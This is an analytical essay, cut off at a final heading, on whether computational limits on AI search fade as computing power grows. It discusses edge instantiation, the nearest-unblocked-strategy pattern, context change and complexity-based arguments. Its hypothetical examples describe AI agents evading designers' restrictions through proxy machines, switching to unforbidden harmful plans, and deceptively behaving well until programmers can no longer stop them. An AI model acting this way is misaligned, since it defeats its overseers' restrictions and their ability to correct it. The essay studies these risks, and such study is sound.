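# Whether computational limits on AI search recede as computing power grows

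## What the bounded-search objection says

An optimizer searches through options and picks one that scores well by some standard. A chess program that compares moves and a system that writes many drafts of an answer and returns the best are both optimizers. One long-standing argument for danger from advanced AI is that if people give a powerful optimizer an imperfectly specified goal, it will find a solution that satisfies the goal as written but that they would have rejected had they foreseen it.

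The bounded-search objection is a reply to that argument. Those who raise it accept that harmful solutions exist among the possibilities, but doubt that a real machine will often find one, because it can examine only so many options before its time or its owner's money runs out. Whether the objection weakens as computers and algorithms improve depends a good deal on what "bounded" means.

### Extreme solutions and failed patches

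The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the fear of unforeseen solutions a standard formulation in *Edge instantiation*. He hypothesized that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the option space, where it looks to them like a weird extreme. The option space is the set of all plans, texts, designs or actions that the optimizer could in principle choose. In one of his examples, a system has the goal of producing as many smiling faces as possible. Smaller faces allow more of them, so the top-scoring plan makes the faces microscopic, although the goal doesn't specify a size.

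The mechanism is fairly general. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimization will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may dislike the result very much.

Yudkowsky's best-known case comes from the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone instructs an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water. The agent's score rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score better than four and the agent floods the workplace. If the designer foresees the flood and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total, the agent can use its 50 kilograms to build a second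 machine, which the rule does not cover. That machine builds others, and they flood the workplace. Capping the score does not obviously help either. If four buckets or more count as 1 and anything less as 0, an agent that maximizes its expected score still gains by building many machines to keep refilling the cauldron, because they raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

The failure of the 50-kilogram rule is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy, a pattern in which programmers forbid one bad solution and the optimizer moves to a similar one that they didn't forbid. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, gives a longer example. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness and find it planning to administer heroin. When they penalize heroin, it plans to administer cocaine. When they penalize every drug on a list, it plans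 to research a drug that is not on the list. In later versions, the AI pays people to administer heroin, or advertises it so that people take it voluntarily.

According to Arbital, the pattern arises only if the system selects options by a criterion that similar options also satisfy, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every option close to a forbidden one, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe is too small, since a person can check every square. Chess is large enough, but the pattern doesn't arise there either because the rules define a win exactly. In the discussion under the article, one critic replied that sensible developers would never build a system to maximize something minus a list of exceptions, so the pattern is evidence against one bad design and shows little about AI in general. The bounded-search objection is a separate one, and would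 apply even to a system designed this way.

### The objection in premises

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines a very general form of the danger argument, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The paper calls this the "weak version" of its law because extinction follows only in the limit of extreme optimization. One supporting premise it considers is that an agent can get around restrictions by acting through proxy agents, much as in the cauldron story.

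The words "in the limit" give the objector an opening. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. The harmful solutions lie at or near the maximum of the scoring function over the whole option space.
2. Real systems generate and score only a few of the options in that space.
3. A system that scores only a few options will seldom reach the maximum or its neighbourhood.

Therefore real systems will seldom choose the harmful solutions.

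Versions of this objection are common. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists, among people's reactions to the danger argument, the claim that an AI cannot take over the world because computational complexity theory limits how intelligent real-world behaviour can be. Heylighen gives a fuller version in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), arguing that interacting variables in open environments produce a combinatorial explosion of possible outcomes, which no physically realizable computer could map and evaluate in full. Heylighen infers that nobody can compute a realistic utility function (a formal measure of how good each outcome is), and that this rules out the scenario in which AI systems with very different goals all converge on seeking power and resources. The inference is incomplete because a machine that cannot evaluate every outcome may still evaluate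 enough of them to find a dangerous plan, and the combinatorial explosion alone does not show how many are enough.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise that real systems score few options. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that perfectly rational agents cannot exist in non-trivial environments. They proposed a more modest standard, "bounded optimality", under which the best agent is the one running the best program for its machine and environment. Soares, who argues that the danger is real, also assumes limited search. In Soares's version of the cauldron story, the program has a set of available actions, a scoring function and a procedure nicknamed "sorta-argmax", which spends some time looking through actions and outputs one with a relatively high score. The cauldron overflows even if the program doesn't find the best action.

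The premise about the maximum is weaker. A flooded workplace has far more water than the designer intended, but it is nowhere near the maximum of a function that rewards more water, since diverting a river would score higher. Yudkowsky also describes an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room passes that test as easily as four buckets do, and the agent could end up with the flood because a subroutine that proposes plans was optimizing for something else, such as using little disk space. So harm may begin well short of the maximum. How far short depends on the goal and the system, and finding out requires evidence beyond a thought experiment.

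### The parts of a search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. Suppose a company wants an advertising slogan. A language model writes 1,024 drafts, a second program scores them, and the company receives the highest-scoring draft. The option space is every text short enough to be a slogan. The language model is the generator, which proposes options, and its tendencies determine which slogans are likely to come up. The scoring program is the evaluator, which usually measures a proxy for what people want. The search budget is the number of options the system can generate and score with the available computation, here 1,024.

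Budgets are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. The bits of selection in a search are the base-2 logarithm of the number of options from which the system picks one. The slogan search picks from 1,024 drafts, or 2^10, so it applies 10 bits. Doubling the number of drafts adds one bit, and multiplying it by a million adds about 20.

This measure is easy to confuse with one that Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Optimization*, which gauges an optimizer by how rare its result is. It divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all possible outcomes, and expresses the fraction in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has hit a target of two in eight, or one in four, which is 2 bits. A 20-bit target is about one in a million. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Measuring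 Optimization Power*, objected that the measure does not include the number of trials, which is the important difference here. Suppose a system scores eight designs and returns one that only a billionth of all possible designs could match. It has applied 3 bits of selection and hit a 30-bit target. The other 27 bits came from the generator, which was already proposing unusually good designs.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

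"Search is bounded" can mean that a system examines a finite number of options, that it examines only a tiny fraction of the possible options, or that the best option it finds falls short of the most extreme one available. People easily shift between these meanings, and growth in computing power affects them very differently.

If a plan is 100 words long and each position has 1,000 candidate words, there are 1,000 to the power of 100, or 10³⁰⁰, possible plans. A system that scores a billion of them covers 10⁻²⁹¹ of the space. With a million times the computing power, it scores 10¹⁵ plans and covers 10⁻²⁸⁵ of the space, which is still practically zero. One dialogue on AI planning, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, calls the space of plans "exponentially huge", and at this size no amount of computing power that anyone could build would make coverage more than negligible.

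The share of possible options a search examines does not settle how far its result falls short of the best one. In *Optimization* Yudkowsky considers a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Trying random arrangements of those atoms, even at the fastest physically meaningful rate, would take many times the age of the universe to produce even a wheeled wagon. Human engineers built a working car after examining almost none of the arrangements. The Corolla is not the best possible vehicle, as Yudkowsky notes, and some arrangements of the same atoms would be faster, safer and more economical, but it is still far into the tail, the rare high-scoring end of the distribution.

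*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) shows that two searches with the same budget in the same space can fall short of the best result by very different amounts. Shu tested search procedures on problems with just 101 options each, small enough to work out the true best option in advance, and gave every procedure 45 steps. One procedure drew options at random from the whole space and reached the region around the best option in 99% of runs. Another made only local improvements from its starting point and reached that region in 21% of runs. Its average distance from the best achievable result was more than 20 times as large as the random procedure's. Because Shu built many of the problems with the best option outside the starting region, the percentages don't measure how often real systems get stuck.

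Shu's explanation rests on a distinction between the best option a system actually visits, the best it could reach given its generator, tools and budget, and the best in the whole space. In terms of scores:

best possible − best found = (best possible − best reachable) + (best reachable − best found)

A larger computing budget most directly helps a system do better among the options already open to it, because it can try more of them. It may not open up any new options. Shu proves that if a search enters a region that its own rules never let it leave, additional computation only lets it explore more of that region. Whether more computing power widens a system's reach therefore depends on how the system uses it.

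Safety depends on the shortfall, not on how many plans the agent compared. A flood does the same damage whether the agent compared ten plans or ten trillion, and an agent that compared ten trillion and chose four buckets has done no harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by formal means, with the danger depending on how competently the system pursues its objective. The paper establishes conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once the AI is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, constraining capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and even produces valuable results.

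The objection is right that AI systems can search only a limited number of options, and they will almost certainly never cover all of them. These limits protect people only if they keep systems far enough from the harmful options. That distance could shrink as search widens, so a system that looks safe today might become unsafe. The quality of the evaluator also matters, because an option with a high proxy score isn't necessarily harmful or successful.

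The question is whether growth in hardware, algorithmic efficiency and spending on inference (the computation a trained model uses when it runs) will let systems reach harmful extremes that they cannot reach now. One answer is that the limit is temporary, because search budgets are growing quickly and larger budgets bring more solutions within reach. Another is that the limit is lasting, because the number of options grows exponentially with the length and complexity of plans, faster than any feasible budget can grow. A third is that the number of options is the wrong measure, because a system that generates good enough candidates can reach extreme solutions after examining very few.

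## The case that the limit is temporary

People who think the limit is temporary usually accept that today's systems search too little to find most harmful solutions, but they expect stronger systems to search further and begin to find them. If they are right, the objection based on this limit gives little reassurance, because the limit is what makes weak systems look safe.

### Normal behaviour in a narrow search

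Yudkowsky calls this the context change problem. An agent whose solutions all look normal may start to produce extreme ones once it can search more of the option space or act in new ways. Arbital's *Context disaster* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its assigned tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers that tickling people makes them smile, so the programmers change the goal to exclude tickling. Then it learns enough about people to find that giving them heroin would produce even more smiles, and eventually its options are as extreme as the microscopic faces in Yudkowsky's earlier example.

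The article also gives a semi-formal definition. Let U be the score the AI uses to choose plans, and let V be the value of the outcome to people, with zero meaning that they never ran the AI at all. Simplified, a context change occurs when:

V(best plan by U among the narrow set of options) > 0

V(best plan by U among the wider set of options) < 0

"Best" in this definition means the best plan the AI has worked out how to achieve, so a system can go through a context change while still examining almost none of its options.

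The slogan search from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose that one draft in ten million makes a false medical claim that the scoring program rates above everything else. A search over 1,024 drafts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a draft, so the company could run the search a hundred times and very probably see only ordinary slogans. If it then generates ten million drafts with the same generator and scoring program, which adds about 13 bits of selection, the chance rises to 63%.

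The philosopher John Danaher has raised the reply that developers can test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before they release it. Arbital compares such tests to drawing balls from a barrel. The draws support a statistical guarantee about the next ball from the same barrel, but not about a ball from a different one. They can still be informative if the barrels are similar, so the dispute is over how similar a narrow search is to a wide one.

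Deception makes the tests even less informative. An AI that understands its programmers may behave well until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky compares this to someone who promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't test their honesty, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an altruist.

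Without deception, the case against testing is weaker. Developers could widen the search gradually and watch for mild failures, such as the tickling, before serious ones become possible. Yudkowsky expects them to patch the mild failures and wrongly conclude that they have removed the underlying tendency. That is partly a prediction about developers' behaviour. The smile story is an invented example of how early good behaviour could mislead, so it isn't evidence of how often that would happen.

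### Seven bits or thirty-three

The post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that among all the plans that would accomplish something hard, such as curing cancer, very few are also friendly to human values. In a 2022 exchange in the comments, collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that this rarity mattered much. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection if one in 100 is good, and about 33 bits if one in 10 billion is. Steinhardt saw no clear difference in kind between the two, and argued that anyone with a method for telling good plans from bad ones could attach an optimizer to it and find the good ones. Steinhardt added that it would be surprising if such a method reached 50 bits and then met a fundamental obstacle.

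Steinhardt made the hopeful point that people could find rare safe plans, but the same reasoning applies to rare harmful ones. Those may be easier to find, because finding a safe plan requires first building a judge that recognizes safety. In the cauldron story, nobody needs to recognize the harm, because the faulty score already ranks the flood above four buckets.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, objected that the search would take too long. He calculated that if judging each plan meant thinking about its consequences for ten hours, finding one worth approving would take 100 million plans, or about 100,000 years. At the odds Steinhardt had actually given, 1 in 10 billion, it would take about 11 million years.

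Steinhardt replied that this is true only if every failed plan looks equally bad. In practice, people can compare two failures and say which is closer to success. When a simulated robot starts learning to do a backflip, asking whether each attempt was a backflip is nearly useless because the answer is always no, but asking which of two attempts was more like a backflip gives the robot something to learn from. If each answer could rule out half of the remaining options, 34 answers would pick out one option in 10 billion, whereas blind search would need around 10 billion draws.

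People would not have to judge every plan themselves. They could train a neural network to imitate their judgements and score the rest, while a second system learns to produce plans that the network scores highly. Steinhardt thought that versions of this technique available in 2022 could easily supply 33 bits. People could also mark which part of a plan was bad. A very sophisticated AI might predict what people would approve even if it had never seen an approved example.

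Habryka answered that comparisons change the problem a good deal, and guessed that if each evaluation took ten hours, even ranking plans would not yield 33 bits in a reasonable time. A thousand evaluations would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Habryka thought detailed feedback was more promising but doubted that people would work out how to give it.

The other half of Habryka's objection was that being able to recognize a good answer often doesn't help much in finding one. Habryka said that assuming it does ignores a substantial part of P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. One example was reversing a hash function, which scrambles data so that nobody can easily recover the original. Anyone can check a guess instantly, but a close guess looks no better than a random one, so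 comparing wrong guesses doesn't help find the right one. Habryka also pointed out that it is easy to tell whether a self-driving car has crashed and much harder to build one that doesn't crash.

Steinhardt then narrowed the claim to the large majority of problems of the kind that come up in machine learning, and allowed for some engineering work. Steinhardt also thought that P versus NP was a poor guide to such problems. Training a neural network is a non-convex optimization problem, which roughly means finding a low point in a landscape with many valleys, where the system can get stuck in a poor one. In the worst case this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. Someone reasoning from that fact would have predicted that neural networks would perform badly, but they perform well.

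Mathematics is a natural place to test Steinhardt's claim, since a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. But people disagree about what AI's successes there show about scale. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis described the results up to then, including one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as laborious constructions that used known approaches and pieces. Ruthenis also considered the reply that "conceptually novel" discoveries are ordinary discoveries at a large enough scale, and found it attractive at first sight. If that reply is correct, more computation should eventually produce novel discoveries too.

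Habryka made two further points about what a larger budget cannot fix. He first suspected that an AI's bad plans would have a structural cause. A Go program that wins one game in 100,000 against an expert is only about 16 bits short of winning half of them, but nobody can turn it into a strong player by copying its lucky wins. Steinhardt suggested adding a multiple of a second cost function, which penalizes disapproval, to the system's original one, and raising the multiple until the system gives approval enough weight. Habryka replied that the trouble was the amount of computation needed, and that a system which succeeds once in a billion tries at $1 each will probably never succeed reliably for anything close to $1.

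Another commenter pointed out that judges make mistakes. Suppose there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, and the judge passes one harmful plan in a million. Then 10⁴⁴ harmful plans get through for each good one. If there are only 100 harmful plans for every good one, the same judge passes 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. Steinhardt thought people could keep reducing the error rate by double-checking and combining sources of information. The commenter answered that the checks are not independent, so a harmful plan that passes one may well pass the next.

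Steinhardt later agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and gave a 50% chance that the true requirement lies between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Steinhardt still thought it unlikely that a method could supply 100 bits and then hit a fundamental obstacle, "as opposed to an engineering / cost obstacle".

This revision matters for computing power because a thousand bits means picking one option from about 10³⁰¹, roughly the number of possible 100-word plans in the previous section's example. Blind search would need a thousand doublings of its computing power to cover that many options. At that scale Steinhardt's optimism depends almost entirely on informative feedback. The distinction between fundamental obstacles and obstacles of computation also helps the objector more than Steinhardt seems to allow, because the bounded-search objection is about how much computation a search needs. The objection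 would hold if that amount always stayed out of reach, even if there were no fundamental obstacle.

### Ways around a hard problem

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The technology writer Ramez Naam used it to argue that AI will not improve explosively. Naam noted that computational chemistry is still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the field began in the 1950s. Naam also offered an analogy in which the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% of its own level.

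In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Gwern argues that Naam's larger mistake is holding the amount of computation fixed, since an AI that gets less from each additional unit can use more units.

As Gwern reconstructs the general argument, the tasks that matter are computationally hard, so any agent can solve only small cases of them. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, earn slightly greater rewards and have little effect in the long run. Gwern disputes nearly every step, and some of the objections depend more than others on growth in computing power.

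Several reasons to think the limit is temporary don't depend on growth in computing power. The theorems that make a problem look hopeless are usually about finding exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need to do. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and no known method is fast on every large instance. But by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An approximate answer may also be enough to do harm, as in the cauldron story.

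An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but if someone puts barcodes on the floor, it always knows where it is. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that a system may find a way to avoid a hard problem. In the discussion below it, a reader asked whether intelligence might come down to trying things, as evolution does, which would make combinatorial explosion a soft limit on it. The respondent answered that engineers manage to design engines and computer chips, though they too would face a combinatorial explosion if they just tried designs until one worked. The respondent accepted that even a superintelligence may be unable to break some codes, but doubted that this would protect anyone, because a superintelligence that cannot crack the keys to a bitcoin wallet might take the owner and the computer apart instead.

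Another reader objected that this last step assumes that such technology is possible and that an AI could develop it in a few attempts with a feasible amount of computation. The success of human engineers is some evidence that design problems often have shortcuts, but it does not show that a particular dangerous plan has one.

Gwern's points about constant factors and brute force depend much more on computing power. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, meaning the differences in speed that come from hardware and well-written code. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster than the other. An agent can also acquire more machines, and Gwern notes that no one has yet reached the limit of possible computation on Earth.

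The benefit of more computing power depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, as in Naam's example, a million times the computing power can handle problems 1,000 times as large. If the work grows exponentially, doubling with each unit of size, the same increase adds only about 20 units.

Gwern also argues that small advantages can add up to large ones. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. Treating that as its chance of winning, Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages in business or science can accumulate in a similar way, and people can also copy an AI onto as many machines as they have available. Running more copies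 takes more hardware. Advantages can accumulate without it, but their accumulation makes any gain from more hardware matter more.

Gwern says that any one of these objections, if true, destroys the argument. That is fair, because the argument depends on every one of its steps, but an AI could still turn out to be weak for some other reason. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, and that anyone who wants to establish limits on what AI can do needs a much more detailed analysis of particular abilities and resources.

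### What the view has to show

The limit is temporary only if growth in computing power lets search close the gap between what systems produce now and what would be harmful. In the slogan example, that gap was about 13 bits, and a budget 10,000 times as large closed most of it. If a harmful plan lies 1,000 bits beyond what the generator tends to propose, no feasible number of extra draws will reach it. The limit would then be temporary only if more computation also improved the generator or made the feedback more informative.

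The system must also evaluate plans as fast as it generates them. Producing a trillion plans achieves little if checking each one requires ten hours of thought or a real-world experiment. A learned evaluator is much faster, but a wide search will also find plans that the evaluator wrongly rates highly. Some of those will be harmful, and others will fail when the system tries them.

Finally, the argument requires that growth in computing power is what lets AI systems overcome the limit. A system can approximate an answer or avoid a hard problem without more computing power. If systems overcome the limit mainly in those ways, the bounded-search objection is wrong about today's systems too, and the limit it describes was never what kept people safe.

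## The case that the limit is lasting

People who think the limit is lasting argue that some problems get harder much faster than computers get more powerful. If a dangerous plan depends on solving one of them, even a computer a million times as powerful may bring the plan only slightly closer to working. The main arguments come from complexity theory, computational physics and the cost of hardware.

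### Optimal, good-enough and cheap solutions

A limit on computation may put only the optimal solution, the one with the highest possible score, out of reach. It may also rule out good-enough solutions, which need only pass some lower mark. Or it may leave good solutions available, but only with more computation than most people are willing to use.

For the bounded-search objection, the mark that matters is the score at which harm begins. Call it h, and let s(B) be the highest score that a system can reach with a search budget B. In the simple case where every option scoring h or more is harmful and the rest are safe, people are safe as long as:

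s(B) < h

A proof that no feasible budget reaches the highest possible score doesn't establish this, because h may be much lower than that score, as in the cauldron story. A limit that rules out only cheap solutions gives even less protection, since it weakens whenever prices fall or someone decides to spend more.

### Hard problems

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that fears about superintelligent AI rest on a word with no technical definition. Nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate what a given amount of it could achieve. Adams, who helped start the AI research lab FAIR, prefers to discuss hardness, which complexity theory defines by the steps and memory a problem requires. The field's results apply to any machine that works on the same principles as existing computers. They cover every possible method, including those nobody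 has invented yet, so even a cleverer reasoner cannot efficiently solve a problem that is hard in this sense.

Adams's examples include solving the travelling salesman problem, deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and packing the most valuable selection of items into a bag with a weight limit. All are NP-complete, which roughly means that an answer is easy to check but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved an efficient method impossible, but considers it very unlikely that one exists.

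The complaint about the word "intelligence" only slightly weakens the argument about search. We can ask, without defining intelligence, whether a system that scores a billion plans will choose more harmful ones than a system that scores a thousand. People can also improve something they cannot define exactly. In a discussion on the news site frontpage, one reader answered a similar complaint by pointing out that programmers make applications more accessible even though most definitions of "accessible" are imprecise.

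Hardness is a better argument, but the bag example shows that it is much weaker when a near-optimal answer is enough. With 100 items there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A standard approximation method guarantees a selection worth at least 99% of the best one in about 100 million steps, which takes roughly a second, so a thief who used it would do almost as much damage as one who packed the bag perfectly.

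Satisfying the logical formula is different because a combination of values that meets every condition but one still fails. Codebreaking is also all or nothing, as in Habryka's example of the hash function. If a harmful plan requires this kind of success, hardness can prevent an AI from finding even a good-enough solution.

Adams proposes to exploit this by building barriers around AI that can be passed only by solving a hard problem. Cryptographers protect messages in the same way, but Adams does not claim to have worked out how to do it for AI. Such a barrier could last, but it would block only the plans that have to go through it. Adams also expects AI systems to run into hard problems that nobody designed, just as people do. Those are less reassuring because an agent can often approximate an answer or change the problem, as Gwern argued, and because people do one another a great deal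 of harm despite facing them.

### Predicting matter

A pseudonymous computational physicist argues that an AI could know every relevant law of physics and still be unable to predict how a new material or molecule will behave. The main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It sets the colour of an LED and helps determine which light a solar cell absorbs. The physicist asks how much computation it would take to predict an unfamiliar material's band gap to within 1%.

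In principle the answer comes from a single equation, the Schrödinger equation. Its solution is a wavefunction, which describes where the electrons are likely to be. Suppose a computer represents space as a coarse grid with 10 points in each dimension, or 1,000 points in all. If electrons ignored one another, the computer could treat each one separately, and the 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt would require only 28,000 numbers. But electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others. The computer therefore has to store a number for every combination of positions:

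1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, before the computer has even begun to solve the equation. Each extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a machine with a million times as much memory could handle only two more electrons.

Physicists get around this by solving an easier problem. Density functional theory works with the density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. In exchange, physicists have to approximate the part of the equation that represents the electrons' interactions. One approximation, LDA, treats the electrons roughly as if they were in a uniform soup. It is fairly fast, but it typically underestimates the band gaps of basic crystals by a factor of two or more. Another method, GW, represents the interactions more accurately and takes far longer. The physicist compares their running times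 on a 128-core supercomputer, counting only the outer electrons and assuming that LDA takes one minute for 100 of them:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | about 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

In this comparison, the computation required for LDA grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and for GW with the fourth power. A million times the computing power would let LDA handle 100 times as many electrons and GW about 32 times as many. More computing power therefore helps a good deal with the approximations, but hardly helps with the exact calculation.

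Even GW misses the 1% target. In the results the physicist cites, the full version was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond. Running the same method on a faster computer would not remove these errors, because they come from the approximation. The argument therefore applies to exact solutions, and also to good-enough ones when a plan needs more accuracy than the approximations can provide.

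Many plans need less. The physicist says that researchers looking for a material with a particular property run a rough simulation on hundreds or thousands of candidates, discard perhaps 90%, run a more demanding simulation on the rest, and make the last few in a laboratory. Each 90% cut provides about 3.3 bits of selection. Someone looking for a harmful material could do the same.

AI may also find better approximations. Yudkowsky says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and that this question became less common after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The physicist replies that predicting a protein's structure is far easier than designing a tiny factory out of proteins, which requires predicting how they respond to outside forces. The physicist also points out that a model trained on approximate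 simulations reproduces their errors.

Sometimes the obstacle is a lack of information. Even someone who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly could not calculate the band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing its impurities, temperature and pressure. In another of the physicist's examples, an AI reads in a note that a password is the name of someone's first cat. If nothing the AI has seen reveals the name, a larger computer won't help.

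The physicist applies these points to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI orders proteins online, persuades someone to mix them, uses them to build microscopic machines and kills everyone at once. The physicist divides the scenario into five steps and, from guesses about each, puts the chance that at least one is "incomputable" above 99%. "Incomputable" here means that the AI could not carry out the step within a few tries and with almost no experiments. The estimate covers only this plan, which the physicist doubts a real AI would choose. The physicist does not conclude that every route to world domination is incomputable.

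If a plan requires experiments, an AI may still succeed, but more slowly and with more mistakes. Each experiment also gives people a chance to discover the plan, so the physicist suggests monitoring for such experiments. This is probably the part of the argument most useful for safety, and growth in computing power does not obviously weaken it. Monitoring offers less protection if people have already given the AI a laboratory for legitimate research, because a harmful experiment may then look like part of that research.

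### The cost of each further gain

*Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 article by Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from "the physical reality of computation". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the things people can. A reader in the discussion on frontpage quoted the article's central economic claim: "If you want to get linear improvements, you need exponential resources".

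As developers use more computation to train a language model, for example, its prediction error tends to fall in inverse proportion to a small power of that computation. If the exponent is 0.05, each 10% cut in the error requires about eight times as much computation, and ten such cuts require more than a billion times as much. The computation needed for blind search rises in a similar way.

An exponential increase in the computation needed does not stop progress while the computation available also grows exponentially. If the computation available for search doubled every year, blind search would gain one bit every year. Dettmers's case therefore also depends on the claim that hardware has little room left to improve.

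In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers argued that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, won't improve meaningfully. Part of the reason is the von Neumann bottleneck, the time and energy it takes to move data between a computer's separate processor and memory. One reader on frontpage explained that adding fast memory near the processor doesn't solve this because a larger memory takes up more space, so the data have farther to travel.

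In an older model from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, GPU progress stops between roughly 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) warned that AI's need for computation was growing so fast that it would soon become a constraint again. But it also found that this need was growing faster than the known theoretical minimum, which suggested that better methods could reduce it substantially.

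Dan Fu, who leads GPU software work at Together AI, answered Dettmers a week after the article appeared. Fu mainly argued that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and inference often used less than 10%. Fu added that the models of the time had been built on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest chips.

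These savings greatly reduce a company's costs but add little to blind search. Going from 5% to full use of a chip would multiply the number of draws by 20, which adds about 4 bits, and a company can make that gain only once. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates much larger gains in effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in efficiency as extra hardware. It estimates that software could multiply effective compute by about 10¹² and chips could multiply it by up to about 10⁶. Together these gains come to as much as 10¹⁸, or about 60 bits if all of it went into extra draws. That is far more than the 13 bits in the slogan example but far less than the 1,000 bits at the low end of Steinhardt's revised estimate.

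Today's chips are also not necessarily the most efficient possible. In *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), a reader named Jeff Brower put the human brain's power use at about 40 watts and contrasted it with AI systems that use megawatts. The comparison suggests that much more efficient machines are physically possible, although people may not learn how to build them soon.

Dettmers's later work shows how much more existing hardware can do. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) describes software that stores each of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in 1.5 bits instead of the usual 16. At that precision, 125 billion weights take up about 23 gigabytes instead of 250, and Dettmers reports that a model of that size now runs on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. An AI agent did the optimization for Apple computers after a single command. Its search avoided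 the physicist's difficulty because an agent can test whether a program is faster by running it.

On the evidence so far, Dettmers's argument mainly implies a limit on cheap solutions. If hardware, software and spending all stopped growing, any solutions still too expensive would stay out of reach, including good-enough ones. It would then matter whether harmful solutions were among them, which Dettmers's conclusion about AGI doesn't settle. According to one reader on frontpage, Dettmers defines AGI as including robotics and expects a lack of robotic experience to hold it back. An AI system without that experience could still find a way to defraud a bank.

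### An obstacle that every harmful plan shares

For the limit to last, s(B) must stay below h at the largest budget that anyone will ever devote to a search, and it must do so when the system uses approximations and experiments as well as exact calculation. The view also has to cover every harmful plan, because a system needs only one that works. Suppose each plan has a 99% chance of containing an impossible step, and that the plans fail independently. Among 100 such plans, the chance that at least one is feasible is:

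1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The system would still have to identify which plan would succeed, which could be difficult if its predictions are poor. Plans that share an obstacle also tend to fail together, so a calculation that assumes they fail independently is too pessimistic. The case for a lasting limit would be much stronger if its proponents could point to a difficult step that every harmful plan requires. Physical experiments are one candidate, but a plan that relies only on software or persuasion wouldn't need them. Breaking a cryptographic barrier is another, provided that the AI can't get what it wants without breaking it.

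The obstacle must also hold for systems that can use other people's results. An engineer can design a bridge without calculating the wavefunction of the steel, because earlier engineers measured how much load steel can bear. An AI that learns from their records can begin its search with much of the work already done.

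## The case that the number of options is the wrong measure

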